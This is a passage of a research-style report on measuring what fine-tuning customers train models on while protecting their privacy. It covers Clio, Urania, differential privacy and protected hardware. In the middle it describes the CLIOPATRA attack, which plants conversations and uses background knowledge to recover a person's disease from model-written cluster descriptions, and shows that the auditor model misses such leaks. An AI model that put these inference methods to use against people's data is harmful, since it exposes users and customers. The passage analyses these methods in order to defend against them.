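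In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that the public tool flagged nothing in a training file, even at a very low threshold. OpenAI accepted the file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. A participant in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* removed the 17 of 900 lines the tool had flagged, but the file still failed. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reported that data including dialogue from films and television passed the public tool but failed Microsoft's check.

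The most useful account in the thread comes from an academic who was training a model to classify political speech. After a rejection, the academic tried SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets for research on political stance, and the service rejected that too. Others could in principle repeat this test, since the data is public. Another participant had trouble with election campaign emails. If such cases are common, the count of finished jobs could miss a whole type of work.

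The screening may be right despite the mismatch. The public tool checks the text it receives, while OpenAI's error message also covers files that would teach a model to break the rules, which a file can do even if no single line looks harmful. But customers can't tell a justified rejection from a mistake, because OpenAI doesn't tell them the threshold or which lines were at fault.

Results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained on an old dataset with the same settings, and the new model failed a test that its predecessor had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. If a census's classifier changed in the same way, a shift in its error rates would look like a shift in what customers do.

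A filter and a census also need opposite settings. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, about a tool for trying out models, explains that the company's caution reduces the risk of missing harmful text but can cause false positives, which is a sensible trade-off for a filter. Pinterest instead tunes its labelling model to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching enough violations, because false positives do the most damage to a count of something rare.

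### Whether to reuse a safety check for statistics

One argument against reuse is that customers agreed to have a program read their files to block harmful ones, not to record their line of work. Microsoft rules out using customer data to improve products without explicit permission, and it presents keeping only a verdict as a protection. Storing task labels would weaken that protection even if no employee read the files.

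Other teams at the provider might also ask for the table. A sales team would find it useful to know which customers train medical models, as would a product team planning its own medical model. Customers can't see inside the service, so they have to trust the provider to keep the labels within the safety team. Those who don't may take their most sensitive work elsewhere, which would also make the census less accurate.

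The argument for reusing the harm check for the census is that both are meant to stop fine-tuning from producing dangerous models. A provider that tests its safeguards on the wrong kind of data may sell a base model whose protections fail after customers fine-tune it, and the people harmed may never have consented to the risk. The extra intrusion is small, since software already reads the files. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, in which models review customers' prompts and outputs without storing them, is a partial precedent.

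The safety argument justifies a census that gives totals to the team testing safeguards, but not a permanent table of customers and their tasks. A provider that runs this census should tell customers before they upload anything, delete the link between customer and label after adding up the counts, and not use the labels in blocking decisions. Letting customers opt out would respect their wishes even more, but those with the most sensitive files would probably opt out first.

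## Summaries and clusters that no employee reads: Anthropic's Clio

A census with a fixed list of labels can count only the tasks that somebody thought to list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system that drafts the list from the data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system sorts people's conversations with Claude into groups and names each group, without any employee reading the conversations. Anthropic has called the system Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

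Clio's published studies are about how people use deployed models. Applying it to training files would require changing several of its parts, and how well it protects privacy is disputed even for conversations.

### From a conversation to a named group

An analyst starts with a question, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads each conversation and answers in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. The analyst can ask several questions about the same conversations to see, for example, how tasks differ between languages. Ordinary software can answer some questions, such as how many messages a conversation contains.

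A second program turns each answer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the vectors into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of its vectors, reassigns the vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. Each round makes this total smaller, or at least no larger:

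total = sum, over all answers, of (distance from the answer's vector to its group's centre)²

The analyst has to choose k, the number of clusters, which can be many thousands for a large sample. Anthropic keeps the exact values it uses secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated abuse could go unnoticed.

The system then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes the groups that remain. For each group, the system gives the model 50 answers from inside the group and 50 similar answers from outside, so that the name can reflect what distinguishes the group. A model then rates the privacy of each name and description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes anything rated 1 or 2. The system arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy,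 with a few dozen broad categories at the top.

Tamkin and colleagues trace one example from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the conversation in a group about technical guidance on developing language models, within a larger group about machine-learning algorithms. The top-level group was named "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A safety team could use the name of the first group, but would learn little from the top-level name.

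Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio, which skips the minimum group sizes and the audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorized employees can link this version's results to individual accounts. Staff have used it to find, for example, a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam. The promise that nobody reads the conversations therefore covers research and general statistics, but not investigations of abuse. A fine-tuning provider that only wants to estimate the mix of what its customers train on doesn't need this version.

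### How well the groups match the data

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread across 20 known categories. Clio placed 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% in a similar test with harmful topics. They believe this was partly because Claude was evasive when it wrote and summarized such material.

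The test was easier than real use in two ways. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one category, so few were hard to classify. Clio also received the 20 top-level categories in advance, so the 94% measures how well it sorts conversations into known categories. When Clio had to create the categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics conversations into a group called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

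Employees also checked some real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, although half of the summaries were of conversations that safety software had flagged. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. About 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

These figures make cluster sizes look more reliable than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that one topic may be split across several clusters just because Claude worded its summaries differently. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, cover more than one topic, but Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to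 measure how common something is, and using clusters to see what each category contains.

A fine-tuning provider could likewise run the clustering first to find out which tasks belong on its list, and then count them with fixed labels.

Cost would not be an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45 for the small model to read and summarize them. At the same 2024 prices, reading 20 lines of 200 tokens from each of 5,000 training files and writing a short description of each file would cost about $6.

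### When the item is a training file

Anthropic has tested Clio on conversations, so applying it to fine-tuning data would extend the method. The most obvious difficulty is that one customer can supply thousands of nearly identical lines. Suppose the furniture shop uploads 50,000 customer messages and 49 other customers upload 1,000 lines each. If Clio treats every line as a conversation, the shop supplies just over half of the data. K-means would probably form several groups made up almost entirely of the shop's messages, perhaps one about late deliveries and another about damaged goods. These groups would easily meet a minimum number of lines, even though each describes a single company. Requiring a minimum number of customers per group would remove them, along with about half of the data.

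Describing each file once would be better. As in the census with fixed labels, a program could draw 20 lines from the file, but a model would then write one short description of them, and k-means would group the descriptions. The shop would count as one customer out of 50. A customer's 90 similar jobs should also count only once towards the minimum group size.

The question also needs to change, because a person in a chat usually states a request, while a training file may contain only messages and one-word labels. The model would have to answer something like "What would a model trained on these examples do?" The wording of the answer would then affect how the files are grouped. If the answer mentions furniture, the shop's file may be grouped with one that trains a model to write furniture catalogues. If it mentions only sorting short messages by department, the file may be grouped with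 a bank's. The first grouping is by subject and the second is by task, so a provider that wants both should ask two questions and group the answers separately.

A description of a private format can identify a company even if it doesn't name the company. For example, a firm that inspects wind turbines might train a model to turn engineers' notes into records with 14 fields and the firm's own nine-level damage scale. A competitor might recognize the firm from those details. Clio's definition of private information covers this case, since it includes anything that could identify a small business. But the auditor model receives only the description, and it would need knowledge of the turbine trade to detect the problem. The provider could avoid most of this risk by having the model that writes the description choose the format from a fixed list ("label", "prose", "structured record") and write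 freely only about the task.

Clio found thousands of groups in a million conversations, but a fine-tuning service may have only a few hundred customers. With 400 customers and a minimum group size of ten, a provider could publish at most 40 groups if each customer belonged to one, and in practice far fewer, because most customers would share a few common tasks. Groups defined by both language and task would be even smaller. If 20 of the 400 customers train on German text and they are spread over eight tasks, at most one of the eight German groups can reach ten customers. Clio's developers now merge some groups that are too small to publish, which keeps the totals complete but puts unrelated activities under one name.

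Small numbers also make it easier to recover what the provider withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, which leaves one with high frustration. The company doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organization. With fine-tuning, it would do so more often. If 40 customers train models on contracts, and the provider reports that 28 use English and 11 use German, the last customer must use another language. Somebody who knows of a Danish start-up in that business could reasonably guess that it is the last customer.

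The effect of requiring a minimum number of customers per cluster also depends on what counts as a customer. Ten subsidiaries of one bank, each with its own account, could meet a minimum of ten and produce a cluster that describes only that bank. The provider would need to count each corporate group as one customer when applying the minimum.

Clio's accuracy figures would not automatically apply to fine-tuning files. A provider would have to repeat the test on files whose contents it knows, including mixed files and files in unusual formats.

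### What Anthropic did with business traffic

The results in the original Clio study came only from people on Anthropic's Free and Pro plans. Anthropic excluded business customers, including those who use its API, which lets customers' own software send requests to Claude. Businesses are the main customers for fine-tuning, so the study provides little information about them.

Anthropic later applied the same methods to API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and companies use Claude. The September 2025 edition used a million pairs of prompts and answers from August 2025, drawn from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's API usage. Anthropic's software sorted each pair in two ways, by O*NET task (O*NET is a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation) and by clustering.

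Under the fixed catalogue, computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API traffic, compared with 36% on Claude.ai. Educational tasks made up 4%, compared with 12% on Claude.ai. Among the more detailed clusters, resolving technical problems in software accounted for 6.1% of requests, marketing and other professional writing for 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data for 1.9%. Customers handed over a task with little or no collaboration in 77% of the API records, while Claude.ai use was split almost evenly between handing over tasks and collaborating on them.

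This analysis is the closest published precedent for a breakdown of what customers fine-tune on. It shows that a provider can analyze business customers' private traffic and publish useful percentages, and Anthropic considers the analysis consistent with its contracts. Business traffic differs from Claude.ai traffic, so estimating what businesses do from what individuals do could be misleading.

But these are shares of requests, not of customers. Anthropic (2026) reported in its January edition that the ten most common tasks had grown from 28% to 32% of API traffic. This could have happened because many customers moved towards the same tasks or because a few large ones sent more requests. API traffic, like any log of ordinary use, is also weak evidence of what customers train models to do.

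Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) uses continuous samples of traffic instead of the earlier week-long ones, and gives separate monthly totals for the API and chat. It also adds a classifier that sorts outputs into more than 30 types, such as explanations, documents and scripts. A similar classifier could label the answers in training files, which would give a safety team part of what it needs to know about format.

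### Questions that worked on public data and failed on real traffic

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own Clio studies (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were a language-technology group at Stanford University, a psychology group at the University of Oxford that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. METR's results came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and the other groups' results came from Claude.ai. The pilot again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

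The researchers wrote the questions but never saw a conversation. They received only the groups, with their descriptions and sizes, after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every description. The staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Those figures exclude one set of Oxford results, which the staff withheld entirely because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made its descriptions misleading.

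Wording matters so much because the model gives an answer even when the conversation doesn't contain one. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it, because readers prefer to sit. Questions about problems are especially risky. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", every conversation ends up in a group that describes a fault. The descriptions can also be exaggerated, such as "uncredentialed legal advice" for ordinary legal guidance.

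Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

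A fine-tuning provider would face the same problem. Testing its questions on public training sets, such as the school mathematics problems that researchers often use, could mislead it, because those sets are tidy, well documented and mostly about one thing. A question that sorts them perfectly could fail on a customer's file of half-finished templates and internal codes. Files that customers have agreed to share would be a better test, though still an imperfect one. If the model answers "unclear" much more often on private files than on public ones, the question probably doesn't suit the private files.

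### Whether the summaries protect anyone

Anthropic's original evidence on privacy came from its own auditor model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a specific organization. That fell to about 1.5% after the first model summarized them. Among the final group descriptions, nearly all scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which had invented private details added, and it classified 98% correctly.

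These figures measure accidental leaks, as judged by a model that looks for identifying details in the text. They don't show what happens when someone tries to cause a leak, or when a reader already knows something about the person.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily a careless design leaks. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. A program grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting an example. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and added a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. After these changes, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

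The filter probably prevented most of the leaks, because the minimum group size removed few of the planted strings. Groups large enough to publish still contained 1,699 of the 1,835. The filter's patterns also covered the kind of string that was planted, which real secrets would not always resemble. The minimum counted conversations rather than people, so one person with 25 conversations could have met it. Clio writes new descriptions instead of quoting, so the 50 leaks are not direct evidence about Clio. They do show why a provider should never illustrate a group of training files with a sample line.

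Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) pose the more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of Clio and attacked that instead of Anthropic's own system. Their attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and knows which models the system uses and the minimum group size. The attacker can also add conversations to the data from a few accounts and read the published descriptions.

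The researchers mixed one artificial medical conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and repeated this for 100 targets. A cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when a description seemed to reveal one. A second version used a language model to interpret the descriptions and guessed when the model found no answer. Guessing without access to Clio's output was right 22% of the time.

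| Models in the local copy | Targets for which the cautious attack gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right | Success of the version that also guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 81% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

The headline figure of 65% therefore comes from a copy of Clio built on Qwen, a family of open models that Anthropic did not design Clio's instructions for. With Claude models, the cautious attack succeeded for 17 of the 100 targets. That is still a bad result for a system meant to reveal nothing about anyone, especially since the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

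The attack was much less effective on larger samples. In another test, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's published studies use between 250,000 and about two million conversations, so the rate there might be even lower, but nobody has measured it.

When Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor model 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. It missed them because it judges the text alone, while the attacker combines the text with what is already known about the target. The auditor's instructions, for example, give a perfect 5 to a summary about severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in the text identifies the person.

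The copy was easier to attack than Clio in at least one respect. Its published procedure checks only the number of conversations in a group, whereas Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so an attacker of Clio would have to control more accounts. Annamalai and colleagues reply that abusers already run networks of automated accounts on Claude, and the Clio study reports several.

When they told Anthropic about the attack, the company questioned its feasibility but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. In the material it released with the pilot, Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward. The company publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were studying. The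 planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample and then pass both automated and human review.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test, giving privacy specialists at Imperial College London the pilot's group descriptions, a list of the harms it wanted to prevent and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks they identified no user and found no violation. But they did link one group to a popular open-source program, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the program's text. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since the link revealed nothing about any person or organization, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

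Annamalai and colleagues object that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out their attack. They have a point, since the specialists worked from finished descriptions and couldn't plant conversations before the sample was drawn. The pilot also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments, because outside researchers know the question in advance. An attacker who is one of them, or close to one, would have less to guess.

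The two results are compatible. The Imperial test is decent evidence that a capable outsider can't identify people from the published groups alone. The attack on the local copy shows that Clio's layers can all fail together against a prepared attacker, and that the auditor won't detect the failure. Neither side has tested planted conversations on Anthropic's real system.

### The same attack on a fine-tuning service

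An attacker trying to learn what a rival trains its models on would have to spend more than someone with a few free chat accounts, because each planted file would have to come from a paying customer. If the provider counts corporate groups, the attacker would also need separate companies or convincing imitations of them. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so an attacker there would have to go through existing ones.

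Other conditions would favour the attacker. A provider with a few thousand files would probably include all of them, so planted files wouldn't have to survive random sampling. The dataset would be closer in size to the 1,000 conversations at which the attack worked best than to the 100,000 at which it mostly failed. Files often stay on the service for months, which makes the attack easier to time. A company's line of business is public, and a competitor may know far more about the company than an age, a gender and a symptom. The Imperial researchers' finding is relevant here, because an internal format can be at least as distinctive as the wording of an open-source program.

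The simplest defence is to publish less. All the attacks and audits so far assume that the attacker can read the descriptions. A safety team choosing test files can keep the descriptions to itself, which leaves the risk that employees learn something about a particular customer. Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by experiment because free-text descriptions are hard to combine with a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. Such a guarantee is much easier to provide for counts from a fixed list. Counts also contain no text for a planted file to influence, although planted customers could still push a small group over the minimum size.

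## Counts with a mathematical privacy guarantee: Google's Urania

Clio protects people by having language models leave out private details. Another approach is to add a little random error to every number before anyone sees it. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system that groups and names chatbot conversations much as Clio does, but with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. This guarantee is easiest to provide for simple counts, which are most of what a fine-tuning provider needs.

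### The definition

Suppose a provider produces its table of tasks twice, once with the furniture shop's file in the data and once without it. Software adds random noise to the counts, so each run could produce many different tables. Differential privacy requires every possible table to be almost as likely with the shop's file as without it, so a reader learns very little about whether the file was included.

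Formally, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in whether they include one protected party, and let E be any set of possible results:

probability of E given D ≤ e^ε × (probability of E given D′) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At an ε of 0.1, including the shop can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. At 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is too high to guarantee much privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this rule, often one in a million.

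Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop fine-tunes a model at all. If ε is 1 and we ignore delta, no published table could justify raising that estimate above 23%.

The limit holds whatever the competitor already knows and whatever else is in the data. The attack that Annamalai and colleagues ran on a copy of Clio relied on planted conversations and background facts about the target, neither of which would help much when ε is small. But differential privacy doesn't hide facts about customers as a group. If nearly all contract-review models work in English, a reader can guess that a known contract-review company's model does too, even if the company's file was never in the data.

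### Counting 2,000 customers

Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers and gives each one a single task label from a fixed list. Removing a customer then changes one count by 1. To hide that change, software can add to each count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. If the distribution's scale is 1/ε, shifting it by 1 changes the likelihood of any value by a factor of at most e^ε. This meets the definition with delta equal to zero.

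With an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 95% of the time it changes a count by less than 3. For a category of 300 customers, or 15% of the total, the published share would usually be between 14.85% and 15.15%, and the classifier's mistakes would affect it far more than the noise. But a category of three customers could easily be published as one or five. An empty category would reach 3 or more about one time in 40, so in a list with 200 empty categories, about five would falsely appear to have at least three customers.

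All this assumes that the provider wrote the list before looking at the data. If software derives the categories from the files, a category's name can reveal a customer, whatever the count beside it. For example, "asylum rulings in Icelandic" would be listed only if at least one customer worked on them. The software therefore has to drop names that apply to too few customers, and it has to use noisy counts to decide which ones.

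The cut-off follows from delta. A category with a single customer may appear with a probability of at most δ. Its noisy count passes a cut-off T only if the noise exceeds T − 1, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives:

cut-off = 1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the cut-off is 1 + ln(500,000), or about 14 customers. Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which also gives 14.

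| Customers in the category | Chance that its name appears |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 in 135,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A use shared by fewer than 14 of the 2,000 customers (0.7%) will therefore usually be missing from the results. A fixed list of uses needs no cut-off, because it is written before any program reads the files. Rare uses can therefore be counted, but only if someone thought to include them in the list.

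Even then, the count for a single rare category is rough, but the provider can add several such counts together. If 40 listed categories have three customers each, their total is 120, and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of about 9. A safety team could learn that roughly 6% of customers do one of the unusual things on its list, but not reliably which ones.

### A firm with 20 files

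In this example, the guarantee protects each customer. A provider might find it simpler to protect each training file, but large customers would then have a much weaker guarantee. Suppose ε is 1 per file and a firm has uploaded 20 files. Removing one file can multiply the likelihood of a result by up to e, so removing all 20 can multiply it by up to e^20, or about 485 million, which means the firm's own ε is 20.

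To prevent this, the provider has to cap what each customer can contribute. The neatest cap gives each customer a total weight of 1, so each of the firm's 20 files counts for 1/20. These weights also turn a count of jobs into a count of customers, and the noise stays at 1.4.

Counting jobs is harder. If each customer can contribute up to 20 jobs, the noise has to be 20 times as large, with a standard deviation of 28. A cap of five jobs lowers the standard deviation to 7, but a customer who ran 90 translation jobs then counts as having run five. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between bias and noise in another Google system. That system sets the cap automatically by privately estimating the 83rd percentile of people's contributions from a random part of the data, then uses the cap to count the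 rest.

Treating a corporate group's accounts as separate customers weakens the guarantee too. A bank with ten accounts, each with an ε of 1, has an ε of 10 as a whole.

Publishing repeatedly weakens the guarantee in the same way. If a provider publishes a table every quarter, each with an ε of 1, the total ε for the year is 4 for any customer who appears in all four. The provider could keep the yearly total at 1 by using an ε of 0.25 for each, but the noise in each table would be four times as large.

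### How Urania writes its descriptions

Urania protects individual conversations, but it shows how to get readable descriptions from noisy counts. As in Clio, software first turns a short summary of each conversation into a vector. It then finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, which adds noise, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. Finally, it counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and skips clusters below a cut-off.

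For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent ones. A language model then writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

The privacy guarantee holds even if the language model makes mistakes in either of its two uses. A planted instruction might cause the model to pick absurd keywords for a conversation, but that conversation can still add at most 1 to each of five counts, and the noise is large enough to mask its contribution. The model that writes the description never receives a conversation. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) bases this second protection on the general rule that any calculation using only a private result is also private.

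The noise can make Urania describe groups that don't exist. If it pushes an empty cluster over the cut-off, the software gives the cluster random keywords, and the model writes a description of them.

Each stage that uses the conversations has its own ε, and these add up:

total ε = ε for the centres + ε for the cluster sizes + ε for the keywords

Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the keyword counts use their ε once, however many clusters there are. Building the keyword list from the private conversations uses more ε. Building it from public data uses none, but the list may then lack the words that matter. In Liu and colleagues' "high privacy" setting, the cluster centres use an ε of 2, and the cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list use 1 each. The total is 5, which allows a result to become 148 times as likely.

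### What the noise costs in detail

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Clio's code isn't public, so they wrote Simple-Clio, a simplified version without a formal privacy guarantee, and treated its topics as the correct answer.

| Total ε, including the keyword list | Share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania captured |
|---|---|
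| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at an ε of 17 to 300 at an ε of 5. The private clustering caused most of the damage because it found fewer usable centres and placed some centres where there were no conversations.

Other measures hardly changed. The average similarity between a Urania summary and the nearest Simple-Clio summary stayed around 0.75 and was highest in the most private setting. This measure covers only the summaries Urania produced, so it doesn't reflect missing topics. A language model preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons, but when it scored the two systems separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

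Urania can lose details that a safety team could use. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. A provider that wants to know its customers' languages would find a fixed language label far more useful than such a broad topic cluster.

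They also tested whether an outsider could detect a sensitive conversation. They made 100 artificial conversations, including a sensitive one about health, and ran each system 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half of the runs. A simple detector then looked for summaries that resembled that conversation. Its score is the chance that it ranks a run with the conversation above a run without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio.

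Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but the test is too small to show that. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap could be due to chance. Urania also ran with an ε of 21, at which the mathematical limit is a factor of 1.3 billion. The main argument for Urania is its proof, which gives the strongest guarantee at low values of ε, where Urania loses the most topics.

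### Systems from 2026

Strong privacy distorts counts much less in larger datasets, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of records. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini, and reports about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. For a provider with 2,000 customers, the same ε would add noise with a standard deviation of about 35 to every count, enough to obscure most categories. The guarantee also covers each conversation rather than each user. Nobody could check the classifications by reading conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their figures as rough guides.

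Some of Urania's developers have since proposed an alternative, Calliope, which replaces the private clustering that caused most of the problems (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026, *CALLIOPE*). A language model picks keywords for each document, and software keeps those whose noisy counts pass a cut-off. A model then proposes topics from the surviving keywords and sorts the documents into them. If ε is small, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, which amounts to drafting a fixed list.

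In tests on six public datasets, Calliope's topic names matched their contents better than Urania's did, especially at small values of ε. Calliope costs more because a model has to process each document several times. On about a million short requests, it cost roughly $175 and Urania $40, so the difference would hardly matter for a few thousand training files.

Combinations of properties are harder to count. Ten tasks, 15 languages and four formats make 600 combinations, so 2,000 customers would average about three per combination, and noise of 1.4 is large relative to that average. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is designed to answer questions about such combinations. It uses the analyst's questions to work out which properties to record. It discovers categories in the data, then asks a model to suggest others that the cut-off may have removed. It then measures noisy counts for small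 sets of properties and generates an artificial table that roughly matches them. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more ε.

With an ε of 1, answers based on SHIP's output were correct for 63% of test questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania's. On a set of only 10,000 artificial conversations, the figures were 71% and 3%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions suit SHIP and that the reference answers use SHIP's three-level category structure. Urania was built for exploring unfamiliar data, so 6% understates its value for that purpose. But a question like "how many customers train German classifiers?" is much closer to the questions that suit SHIP.

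As tested, SHIP and Calliope protect single records. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, notes that Urania's per-conversation guarantee sets no fixed limit on privacy loss for a user with many conversations. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, can protect whole users. It splits each record's weight among a few concepts from a preset list, adds up each user's weights, and scales the total down if it exceeds a cap. A customer with mixed files could therefore count partly as classification and partly as summarization.

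Razeghi tested this on product and restaurant reviews. When the system added noise to the whole list of concepts before choosing ten to publish, those ten kept nearly all the weight of the true top ten. In a separate test, Razeghi added a rare concept to the list and planted a few records about it, but the concept seldom appeared among the published ten. Publishing only ten was a choice, because once the software has added noise to the whole list, a provider can publish every count without further loss of privacy.

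### Hardware that shows which program read the data

Noise protects customers from people who read the published table, but it doesn't stop the provider's employees from opening the files. Customers also have to trust that the provider added the noise. Google has dealt with both problems in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech.

The system uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. They keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't read it, and they produce signed evidence of which program is running. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how Recorder uses them to learn what people record. If a phone's owner has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service,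 which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics, and only noisy totals leave the protected area.

Google publishes the programs' source code and records the approved versions in a public log, so outsiders can check which code may process the data. The policy also fixes ε and δ and limits how often the system can use each upload. Without that limit, a provider could repeat the count many times and average the noise away. Developers can change the question they ask the language model without weakening the guarantee, even if they design the question to single out a particular person.

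Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user for their example. But Cheu and colleagues say the system applies its guarantee to each upload, so a whole user gets that level of protection only if each phone sends one upload in the period covered. They plan to let the system group several uploads from one person.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In slides from a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current processors. Cheu and colleagues add that the length of encrypted data and the timing and memory access patterns of programs can leak information. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that adds cryptographic aggregation, so that privacy depends less on any one party or device.

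Processing speed probably wouldn't prevent a census of training files. Tandon reports batches of up to about 100,000 inputs on ordinary processors, which is enough for 20 lines from each of 5,000 files. Private clustering in the protected hardware is future work, but a census with fixed labels doesn't need it.

Unlike Recorder, a fine-tuning service already holds a readable copy of every training file. Protected hardware could show customers what the census program did with their files, but it couldn't show that no employee or other program had read that copy. Showing that would require customers to upload encrypted files and the provider to train on them inside protected hardware too.

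## Reading the tuned model instead of the training file

A provider has the tuned model's weights as well as the training file. Training changed those weights in response to the examples in the file, so comparing the tuned model with the base model can reveal something about the data without anyone opening the file.

Many fine-tuning jobs produce a LoRA adapter, which leaves the base model's tables of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thinner tables to each one. If a weight table is 4,000 by 4,000 and the thinner tables are 16 wide, training adjusts 128,000 numbers for that table instead of 16 million.

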